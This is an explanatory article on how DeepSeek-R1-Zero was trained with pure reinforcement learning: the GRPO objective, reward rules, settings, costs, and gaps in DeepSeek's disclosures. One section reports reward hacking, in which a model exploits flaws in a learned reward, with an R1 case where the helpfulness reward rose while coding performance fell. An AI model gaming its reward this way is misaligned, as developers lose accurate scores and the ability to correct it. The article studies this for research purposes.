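# DeepSeek-R1-Zero: what a documented large reinforcement-learning run shows about reasoning models, and what it cannot show

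## What is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and why is it used as evidence?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a model that had only been through its initial training on raw text, then trained it by trial and error on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer can check. This training included no worked solutions to copy. Over thousands of training steps, the model's scores on competition mathematics rose steeply, and the reasoning it wrote before each answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands (a token is a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download, along with an unusual amount of detail about the training run.

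The related model DeepSeek-R1 made the news and was the one people used, but researchers keep returning to R1-Zero because it is one of very few large training runs of its kind with a public record. They want to know whether what they find in small experiments would also happen in a large run.

### The vocabulary

One arithmetic question can carry most of the terms. What is the sum of the first twelve odd numbers? (It is 144.)

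A *base model* is a language model that has only been through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given the question about odd numbers, a base model may answer it or may write another exam question, since both are plausible continuations. Developers usually correct this with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). They collect questions with good responses, such as a worked solution ending in 144, and train the model to reproduce those responses.

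*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no such solution. The model produces several attempts, each gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For chatbots, the score has often come from a second neural network that estimates what people would prefer. A *verifiable reward* comes instead from a program, which gives 1 if the final answer is 144 and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, the program runs the submitted code against test cases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) predates R1-Zero. The open training recipe Tülu 3 already included it in 2024, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

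The *chain of thought* is the text a model writes before its final answer. For the sum of the first twelve odd numbers, it might be: 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 5 = 9, these are all squares, so twelve terms give 12² = 144. A reward for accuracy depends only on the final answer, so a chain that is clumsy or half in another language scores the same as an elegant one that reaches the same answer.

*Distillation* means training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. If a large model writes out the odd-number solution and many thousands of others, and a small model learns to reproduce them, this is ordinary SFT on machine-written examples.

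R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model. It contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the tokens "144" and "France" may pass through different ones. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, whereas a *dense* model uses all of its parameters for every token.

That leaves the scores. Suppose a model tries the question four times and answers 144, 144, 132 and 156. Its *pass@1*, the average share of single attempts that are correct, is 50%. Its *cons@4* is a full mark, because the most common of the four answers is right. Now suppose the answers are 144, 132, 132 and 156. Pass@1 drops to 25% and cons@4 to zero, but *pass@4*, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, is still a full mark. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the formula is

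pass@1 = (1/k) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ),

where k is the number of attempts per question and pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek uses 64 attempts per question for AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest that serves as a benchmark, and 8 for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The choice between these scores matters a good deal: the first version of the preprint gives R1-Zero 71.0% on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and 86.7% by cons@64.

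### R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero is distinctive because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT first, an approach called pure RL or "zero" RL. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, each between its own tags. DeepSeek deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy, so that it could see what developed without prompting. The supplement to the DeepSeek-AI team's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains why DeepSeek skipped SFT. Human-written solutions tend to omit the checking and backtracking that went into finding them, and DeepSeek suspected that training a model to copy such solutions would narrow its search for good ways to reason.

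"Pure" refers to the training done after pre-training. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which, according to the same supplement, contained plenty of mathematics and code, including a significant volume of written-out reasoning. Anyone arguing that R1-Zero acquired a habit from nothing has to account for this earlier exposure.

DeepSeek-R1 also started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but was trained in several stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought, called "cold-start" data. Many of these were R1-Zero outputs that people and another model had rewritten into readable prose. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, but added a reward for sticking to one language because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning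 examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning used both checkable answers and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 is a better assistant than R1-Zero but much weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning does. If R1 writes "wait, let me check that", the phrase could come from reinforcement learning or from a polished training example. R1 tends to reason in the first person singular, while R1-Zero more often writes "we" or avoids the first person, and the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint attributes R1's vivid style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Pre-training, the prompt and the reward are the only possible explanations for what R1-Zero writes.

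R1-Zero was trained with pure reinforcement learning, while R1 also had two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. Popular accounts often confuse the two models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, for instance, describes pure reinforcement learning as the technique that created R1.

### The documents

DeepSeek has described the run in three main publications, and they differ in length and sometimes in their numbers.

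- The January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, sets out the method, the prompt, the headline results and a short comparison of distillation with direct reinforcement learning.
- The *Nature* paper appeared on 17 September 2025. The paper itself takes up six pages. Its supplement is many times longer and covers the training data, computing costs, changes in the model's reasoning during training, the length of the chains of thought and a safety evaluation. The reviewers' reports and DeepSeek's replies are public too.
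- The January 2026 preprint is a revision of the first one, under the same title, and folds much of the supplement's material into a single document.

DeepSeek's figures below come from the January 2026 preprint unless another version is named. Figures can differ between versions. The 2025 preprint gives R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 as 71.0%, while Nature Asia's *人工知能:DeepSeek-R1 AIモデルの背後にある科学* (2025), a press release in Japanese and English about the *Nature* paper, gives it as 77.9%.

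### The gap that R1-Zero is supposed to bridge

Reinforcement learning on a language model takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate many full responses to each question before it can learn from them. University groups have limited access to chips, so most academic RLVR experiments use models of roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) tests its method on five models of between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) covers models of 3 to 32 billion. The leading laboratories train far larger models and publish little about how they do it.

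Model size sometimes changes an experiment's conclusion. The causal-reasoning experiments compared RLVR with SFT on probability questions at three levels: which things tend to occur together, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened had things gone otherwise. On the first two levels, RLVR generalised better than SFT in models with at least 7 billion parameters when the training and test questions came from the same level. In 3-billion-parameter models, it did worse. Those models failed to reason both before and after training, so there was presumably little successful reasoning for the reward to strengthen. A group that could afford only the smallest model would have reached the opposite conclusion about which method to use.

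In other cases the effect appears at small scale but is weaker. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies how the reasoning text of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters moves away from ordinary language during training. These models do drift, but their reasoning does not become as illegible as some reasoning traces from frontier models. Someone who studied only the small models would therefore underestimate how severe the problem can get.

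Companies also rely on small experiments to decide whether to attempt large ones, with more money at stake. DeepSeek reports that it first experimented with a model of about 30 billion parameters, found the results promising, and so scaled up to R1-Zero. The larger run succeeded, but one success doesn't show how often scaling up fails, and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

R1-Zero is useful as evidence because it resembles the academic experiments in everything except scale. It uses checkable answers and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm common in academic work that scores each response against others to the same question. The *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models* experiments, for example, use GRPO with 8 responses per question; R1-Zero used 16. Much of the resemblance comes from R1-Zero's influence on later work. According to *RAST* (2025),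 a paper on transferring reasoning behaviour from small models to large ones, DeepSeek's release introduced the zero-RL approach, which open-source researchers then worked to replicate, extend and interpret. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have influenced almost all reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025.

The typical argument is that a small experiment finds some effect, R1-Zero appears to show the same effect at 671 billion parameters, and the effect therefore probably holds for the large models that nobody outside the laboratories can inspect. Every step of this argument can go wrong. R1-Zero is a single run, and outsiders cannot repeat it exactly because DeepSeek has not published the training data. It also dates from January 2025, yet the argument uses it to draw conclusions about much newer systems. R1-Zero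 is no longer the only large example, since *Ring-Zero* (2026) takes the zero-RL approach to a trillion parameters.

### Three things that "scale" can mean

When someone asks whether a finding "holds at scale", they could mean the size of the model, the amount of reinforcement learning, or the range of tasks. Switching between these meanings causes a lot of confusion.

*Model size* can mean total parameters or parameters active per token, and the two differ in a mixture-of-experts model such as R1-Zero. R1-Zero has about 21 times as many total parameters as a 32-billion-parameter dense model, but it activates only 37 billion per token, close to the dense model's 32 billion. Total parameters are the better guide to how much a model can store, and active parameters to the compute needed to produce each token. Which of them governs how a model responds to reinforcement learning is an empirical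 question, and citing R1-Zero as a "671B result" assumes that total parameters do.

*Reinforcement-learning compute* is the amount of computation used in the trial-and-error stage of training. For R1-Zero, this stage took 512 Nvidia H800 chips roughly 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot by academic standards, but a much smaller model can use a similar amount. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports training a dense model of only 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because chips differ and a small model generates far more text per GPU-hour than R1-Zero, which has 37 billion active parameters. Still, the 8-billion-parameter model had a very long training run, so calling it "small-scale" would be unclear without specifying whether that refers to model size or compute.

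A larger model can also need less reinforcement-learning compute to reach the same performance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) summarises a comparison from the same scaling project, in which a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters matched and then overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

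*Breadth of tasks* is the range of problems used in training. R1-Zero's range is wider than that of an experiment on a single set of school mathematics problems, but narrower than what people ask of an assistant. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) applies pure RL to smaller models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and extends it to open-ended chat and writing, which have no single right answer to check against.

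Size, compute and breadth are hard to vary separately in practice, because a very small model cannot learn from hard problems that it never solves. In one part of the language-drift experiments, for example, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) was the only dataset that both came with written-out reasoning and was learnable by all three of the small models. R1-Zero differs from such an experiment in size, compute and breadth all at once, so if it behaves differently from a small model, we cannot tell which difference was responsible. We learn more if it behaves the same way, because the finding has then held despite all three changes, unless their effects happened to cancel out.

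## How was R1-Zero trained?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by repeating a cycle of sampling responses, scoring them and updating the model's weights. The run ended after 10,400 updates. The earlier question about the sum of the first twelve odd numbers can illustrate the cycle.

### From a question to 16 responses

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek had to prompt it with text that a solution would naturally follow. The prompt template, printed in *DeepSeek-R1*, introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. It shows the tags that should enclose the reasoning and the answer, presents the question as the user's message, and ends where the assistant's reply would begin.

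The model then writes 16 separate responses. DeepSeek sampled them at *temperature* 1, which means that each possible next token is chosen with the probability the model assigns it. A lower temperature would favour the most likely tokens and make the responses more alike. The algorithm would then have less to learn from, because it learns only from differences between responses to the same question.

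In each round of generation, called a *rollout*, the model produced 8,192 responses to 512 questions. DeepSeek split these at random into 16 batches of 512 responses and used each batch for one training step, so the whole run had 650 rollouts. By the last batch of each rollout, the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the responses it was learning from.

Training on stale text can make a model improve less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct responses. One used only responses from the starting model, and the other kept generating new ones from the current model. They did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later, once the current model had diverged from the starting one. R1-Zero's sixteen updates per rollout are a compromise between fresh text and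 fast training.

DeepSeek also states that each step covers 32 unique questions, which is consistent with the random split only if the 16 responses to a question stay in the same batch. If DeepSeek had shuffled individual responses, a typical batch of 512 would have included responses to about 330 different questions.

A few very long responses can delay an entire rollout. To shorten the wait, DeepSeek used the base model's ability to predict several tokens ahead, which lets the model draft text quickly and then confirm the draft. Checking answers also takes time, so DeepSeek ran the checks in parallel with other work, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

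### The questions and the checks

Scientific American reports that DeepSeek responded to peer review by clarifying what kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek lists four sets of reasoning questions, all in Chinese or English.

| Set | Questions | Content | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international olympiads | Compare the final number, expression or equation with a reference answer |
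| Code | 17,000, plus 8,000 on bug fixing | Algorithm-competition problems; bugs from real GitHub issues | Run hidden tests of correctness and speed; run unit tests on the repaired code |
| STEM | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions with four to eight options | Match the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers and puzzles from the web; generated puzzles | Match the option or number |

Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the STEM set, biology 30.7% and physics 15.5%, and the rest covers subjects such as medicine. The generated logic puzzles include ciphers, the game of 24 (combining given numbers to make 24) and "Zebra" puzzles (working out from clues who lives where and owns what). Other generated puzzles turn a programming problem and its test cases into a reasoning question.

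DeepSeek took its mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 to keep benchmark questions out of training. It also filtered out text that shared a sequence of ten words or tokens with a benchmark question, but it says this filter cannot catch paraphrases.

Each response earns two rewards, and DeepSeek adds them with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward.

The accuracy reward is 1 or 0 for mathematics and STEM questions. In mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that the grading program can find it. For code, DeepSeek describes the tests but doesn't say whether a solution that passes only some of them earns part of the reward. The format reward depends only on whether the model puts its reasoning between the required tags.

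### Why DeepSeek left neural networks out of the reward

In *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, DeepSeek used a neural network called a *reward model* to score the responses. It trained R1-Zero without one.

The main reason was *reward hacking*, in which a model finds responses that score well because of flaws in the scoring, not because they are better. A neural reward model has many such flaws, and a long training run gives the model being trained many chances to find them. Retraining the reward model to fix the flaws takes computing power and complicates the training.

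DeepSeek gives an example of the problem from R1, where a reward model judged helpfulness. As training went on, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage. The example is good evidence about helpfulness scores, but weaker evidence about a network trained to judge mathematics, because mathematics has a much clearer target.

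DeepSeek also tried *process reward models*, which score each step of the reasoning as well as the result. It ran into three difficulties. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling is too slow. Third, a process reward model is still a neural network and is open to reward hacking. DeepSeek found these models useful for picking the best of several finished responses, but judged that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

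Rule-based grading has weaknesses too. More than a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, so a response can earn full marks by luck. A response can also earn full marks if errors in its reasoning cancel out.

### From scores to advantages

GRPO does not use the rewards directly. It first converts each one into an *advantage*, which measures how a response did compared with the others in its group:

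Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆).

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, "mean" is the average reward of the 16 responses, and "std" is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how spread out they are. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses give 144 and the other 12 are wrong. Ignoring the format reward, the average reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

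The same calculation for other groups shows how strongly the numbers depend on difficulty.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard question and penalizes a lone failure on an easy question just as strongly.

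If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the question from that group. (The formula would otherwise divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).) A model that solves a question 90% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in about 19% of groups. At 99% the figure is 85%, and a question that the model solves only 1% of the time produces 16 failures just as often. Most of the learning therefore has to come from questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

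The format reward changes this calculation mainly at the start of training. Suppose it is also either 1 or 0, and 6 of the 12 wrong responses lack the tags. Correct responses now have a reward of 2, wrong but tagged ones 1, and wrong and untagged ones 0. Their advantages are about +1.44, +0.16 and −1.12, so training makes the wrong but tagged responses slightly more likely. The model can learn the format even from a question it never solves. Once every response has the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each and no longer affects the advantages.

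Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct solution to the odd-number question begins with an irrelevant digression, the digression gets +1.73 too. Lucky guesses are also rewarded. A model guessing at random on a four-option question would be right about 4 times in 16, and those guesses would get the same reward as four sound derivations. The effects of lucky guesses should roughly cancel out over thousands of questions, because no way of writing makes a random guess more likely to be right. Sound reasoning does raise the success rate, so the training can favour it even though no single reward distinguishes it from luck.

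### The weight update

With the advantages in hand, GRPO adjusts the model's weights to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) × Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ) ],

where

ρᵢ = πθ(oᵢ|q) / πold(oᵢ|q)

and

Dᵢ = πref(oᵢ|q) / πθ(oᵢ|q) − log(πref(oᵢ|q) / πθ(oᵢ|q)) − 1.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) is the objective that training tries to increase.
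- q is the question, oᵢ is the i-th response, and G is the number of responses in the group, here 16.
- E is the average over questions from the training set and over the responses that the model samples for them.
- πθ(oᵢ|q) is the probability that the current model would write response oᵢ to question q. In reinforcement learning the model is called the *policy*, hence the π.
- πold is the model as it was when it wrote the responses, and πref is a *reference model*, a saved earlier copy.
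- ρᵢ is the ratio of the new probability to the old. It equals 1 if nothing has changed and 2 if the response has become twice as likely.
- Aᵢ is the advantage.
- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, and ε sets how wide the range is.
- Dᵢ estimates the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the current model has moved from the reference model, and β sets how much that movement costs.

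Without clipping and the KL term, training would simply raise ρᵢ when Aᵢ is positive and lower it when Aᵢ is negative. Clipping and the KL term keep the model from changing too much or too quickly.

*Clipping* limits how much one set of responses can change the model. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, it removes the incentive to raise the ratio above 1 + ε for a response with a positive advantage, or to lower it below 1 − ε for a response with a negative one. Clipping has no effect on the first batch after a rollout, because the current and old models are then identical and every ratio is 1, but it can affect the other 15 updates.

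The clipping parameter ε is usually 0.2. DeepSeek set it to 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, and credits team member Zhibin Gou with proposing such wide clipping. DeepSeek does not state the value for R1-Zero, but the two runs share their learning rate, KL coefficient, temperature, group size and batch size, so 10 is a reasonable guess.

That value makes the rule very loose. The lower end of the range becomes 1 − 10 = −9, which no ratio of probabilities can reach, so the rule doesn't limit how far an update can lower the probability of a response with a negative advantage. The upper end becomes 11. If a token in a correct response has a probability of 1%, the incentive to make it more likely runs out at 11%, instead of 1.2% with ε = 0.2, so rare choices that work can become common much faster.

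DeepSeek warns that a low ε cuts off learning for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that changing the upper clipping limit in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changed the level at which performance flattened out. A small experiment with ε = 0.2 may therefore differ from R1-Zero in an important way besides size.

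Even at the usual setting, if a token has become more likely since the rollout but belongs to a response with a negative advantage, the formula does not limit how strongly the update lowers that token's probability. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) aims to add this limit.

The *KL term* penalizes drift from the reference model. Dᵢ is zero when the current and reference models agree and positive whenever they differ. If a token is twice as likely under the current model as under the reference model, its D is about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty is about 0.0002, while advantages are usually around 1. In *DeepSeekMath*, β was 40 times as large.

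DeepSeek weakened the KL term's restraint further by replacing the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. It reasoned that the model might need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that a fixed reference would hinder this. The KL term therefore limited how much R1-Zero changed in each 400 steps, but did little to keep it close to the base model over the whole run.

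One detail of the objective remains uncertain. DeepSeek writes it for whole responses, as above, while *DeepSeekMath* has it token by token, with a separate ratio for each token. R1-Zero's training almost certainly worked on tokens as well, given DeepSeek's warning that a low ε cuts off learning for many tokens. What the formula for whole responses leaves open is how the contributions of the tokens add up, and there are at least three versions in use:

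- *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. Every response has the same total weight, so each token of a wrong 10,000-token response gets only a tenth of the penalty that it would get in a wrong 1,000-token response.
- *PrAg-PO* (2026) averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which gives every token equal weight. Most reinforcement-learning software libraries now do this, according to the same paper.
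- *Probe with Participation Trophies* adds up the tokens of each response without dividing by its length.

The choice affects whether long responses get an advantage over short ones, which matters for explaining why R1-Zero's responses grew.

### GRPO compared with PPO

GRPO is a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which many developers had used for reinforcement learning on language models. Both use the same clipping, but they differ in how they calculate whether a response did better than expected.

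PPO trains another neural network, the *value model*, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. The advantage of a token then depends on how the outcome compares with the prediction at that point. GRPO uses the average reward of the group as its prediction. This saves a lot of memory, because the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counts two sets of weights for GRPO (the current model and the reference model) and three for PPO.

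A value model is also hard to train for this kind of task. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, note that the reward typically arrives only at the last token, so the value model gets little guidance about earlier tokens. DeepSeek adds that long reasoning makes its predictions even less reliable. Because a model may find an error late in its reasoning and start again, it is hard to predict from the early text whether the final answer will be right.

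*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is equivalent, in the limit, to an algorithm with access to an ideal value function. This gives a theoretical justification for using the group average in place of a learned value model, though it does not establish how well a group of 16 works.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite using MATH, a set of competition math problems. The model has a mixture-of-experts design with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ (lambda) setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close to matching GRPO when λ was 1.

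The definition of λ suggests why. PPO usually computes the advantage of the token at position t as

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where each δ is the change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next, plus any reward that arrives at that token. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and leave the final reward minus the prediction at position t. With λ = 0.95, the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token that separates it from position t. At a distance of 100 tokens it has a weight of about 0.6%, and at 1,000 tokens it has practically none. The early part of a long response then learns almost entirely from the value model's own predictions, which are unreliable for exactly this kind of text.

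PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty differently. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the penalties add up over a long response. DeepSeek suspects that this indirectly discourages long responses. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the objective.

The comparison covers one model and one type of task, so it cannot show which algorithm would have done better at 671 billion parameters. But it gives little reason to think R1-Zero's success depended on GRPO. With the right λ, PPO did nearly as well, though it needed more memory and tuning.

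### The settings

The table sets R1-Zero's main settings beside those that DeepSeek had used a year earlier for its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

| Setting | R1-Zero | *DeepSeekMath* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Model after SFT |
| Source of the reward | Rules | Learned reward model |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Responses per question | 16 | 64 |
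| Responses per training step | 512 | 1,024 |
| Training steps per rollout | 16 | 1 |
| Length limit in tokens | 32,768, later 65,536 | 1,024 |

The *learning rate* controls how far each update moves the weights. R1-Zero's learning rate was three times the earlier model's, its KL penalty was far weaker, and it made 16 updates from each rollout instead of one. All three changes let the model move further from its starting point for a given amount of generated text. The length limit started at 32 times the earlier model's, and DeepSeek doubled it at step 8,200, when performance and response length both jumped.

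Two runs can both use GRPO and still differ in clipping, KL penalty, length limit and how they average over tokens, so these settings are worth checking before comparing R1-Zero with a small GRPO experiment.

### Counting the questions

R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions, for a total of 332,800 counting repeats, and the model generated 16 responses each time a question was used.

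DeepSeek describes the run as 1.6 *epochs*, or full passes through the training questions. Dividing 332,800 by 1.6 gives a training set of 208,000 questions. But the four reasoning sets contain only 80,000 questions, or 88,000 if the 8,000 bug-fixing problems are counted separately from the 17,000 coding problems. (DeepSeek's text lists them separately, while its summary table gives 17,000 for both kinds together.) At that size, 10,400 steps would make about four epochs, and 1.6 epochs would take only 4,000 to 4,400 steps.

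DeepSeek does not reconcile these numbers. Its list also includes 66,000 general questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, but it used those for R1. Adding them all would still bring the total to no more than 166,000. R1-Zero may have trained on more reasoning questions than DeepSeek describes, or the figure of 1.6 epochs may be wrong or based on a different way of counting.

The model had little chance to memorise answers if it saw each question about 1.6 times. It had more chance if it saw each one four times, with 16 attempts each time, although it was never shown a reference answer and could learn only that one of its own answers had scored well. The discrepancy between these figures also makes it harder to compare R1-Zero with small experiments, which often repeat a much smaller set of questions many times.

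### The cost

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run's 101,000 GPU-hours cost about $202,000, or just under four cents per response. A rollout and its 16 updates took about 18 minutes on average.

The often-quoted $294,000 is DeepSeek's total for R1, and more than two-thirds of it went on R1-Zero. The rest went on creating data for supervised fine-tuning ($10,000) and training R1 itself ($82,000).

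These figures exclude the training of the base model. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite a total of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for training DeepSeek-V3, the assistant that DeepSeek built from the same base model, and most of that went to pre-training. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero and R1 also leave out salaries and earlier experiments, such as those on the 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different type of chip. The $202,000 is therefore the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already has the base model, the questions, the software and the right settings. Finding those settings would cost more, and DeepSeek doesn't estimate how much.

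## What do the reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

DeepSeek's reports describe the R1-Zero run in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt something similar, but not to repeat it. The table shows what outsiders can and can't read or download.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Final weights of R1-Zero, R1, the base model and six distilled models | Checkpoints saved during the run |
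| Algorithm | GRPO objective, prompt template, reward rules | How the contributions of individual tokens add up |
| Settings | Learning rate, KL coefficient, temperature, group size, batch size, length limits | R1-Zero's clipping range, any learning-rate schedule |
| Training questions | Categories, rounded counts, general kinds of source | The full set of questions and answers, the method of selecting them |
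| Pre-training text | Total size, main languages, broad type | The text itself, a list of sources |
| Software | Code for running the finished models | Code for training them |
| Cost | Type of chip, hours, assumed rental price | Cost of earlier experiments |
| Course of the run | Graphs of accuracy, response length and certain words | The responses behind the graphs |
| Failures | Short accounts of what DeepSeek tried and why it stopped | Scores and settings for most of those attempts |
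| Comparisons | Tests of single design choices on small models | The same tests at 671 billion parameters, repeated runs |

### What the weights allow

The final weights are the most useful thing DeepSeek released. Anyone with enough hardware can give R1-Zero new questions or compare it with its base model on the same problems, without relying on DeepSeek's figures. The hardware requirement is substantial, though. DeepSeek's instructions for running R1, which is the same size, split the model across 16 H800 chips.

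DeepSeek released the final weights of R1-Zero but no checkpoints from earlier in the run. Its most interesting claims are about how the model changed during training, and for those other researchers have only DeepSeek's graphs. For instance, DeepSeek reports that the word "wait" was nearly absent from R1-Zero's reasoning early in training and became much more common after step 8,000. With a checkpoint from every thousand steps, other researchers could find out whether the early model was already checking its work in different words.

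The missing checkpoints also prevent an experiment on the length limit, which DeepSeek doubled at step 8,200. Someone with the checkpoint from just before the change could continue training with the old limit and see how much of the jump in accuracy and response length still happened. DeepSeek reports no such comparison.

### What happened to the data?

DeepSeek has announced more data than it has made available through its papers. In the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it promises "data samples" alongside the models. In the January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, it announces the release of the data for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but gives the web address only as "xxx". This looks like a placeholder left over from the submitted manuscript, because DeepSeek writes in the next sentence that it uploaded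 the data as an attachment for the review process.

Samples can show what the questions look like, but researchers would need the full set to retrain the model or to check independently for overlap with benchmarks. The full set would also show whether R1-Zero saw each question 1.6 times or about four times.

DeepSeek describes R1's data more precisely than R1-Zero's. It gives the exact number of supervised examples for R1 (804,745) and their average length in each subject. It also says that the programming problems behind R1's cold-start data came from two competition sites, with 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. For the 17,000 algorithm problems in the reinforcement-learning set, it says only that they resemble those on sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode. In its list of contributions, DeepSeek credits Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao with work on the strategy for selecting the reinforcement-learning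 data, but it doesn't explain the strategy in its description of the data.

The difficulty of the training questions matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. With the same algorithm, a model would learn faster from questions filtered to a suitable difficulty than from unfiltered ones. If a small experiment learned more slowly than R1-Zero, the cause could be its questions rather than the size of its model.

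Less is known about the pre-training text. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, collects DeepSeek's statements on the subject. In one, the company says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. In another, it says the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base consisted exclusively of web pages and e-books (some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models). Both statements can be true, since the licensed data may have gone into other models or may itself include e-books, but readers cannot tell whether either is the case.

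### Could benchmark questions have leaked in?

DeepSeek discusses contamination in fair detail. Its filter removed about six million texts from the mathematical pre-training data alone. The filter can miss paraphrases, so DeepSeek warns that contamination may still affect benchmarks released before 2024.

That warning probably also applies to AIME 2024, the source of R1-Zero's best-known score. The contest took place in the first weeks of 2024, and the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, which left months for discussions of the problems to appear online. The questions used for reinforcement learning came from competitions before 2023, so any leak would most likely have come through pre-training.

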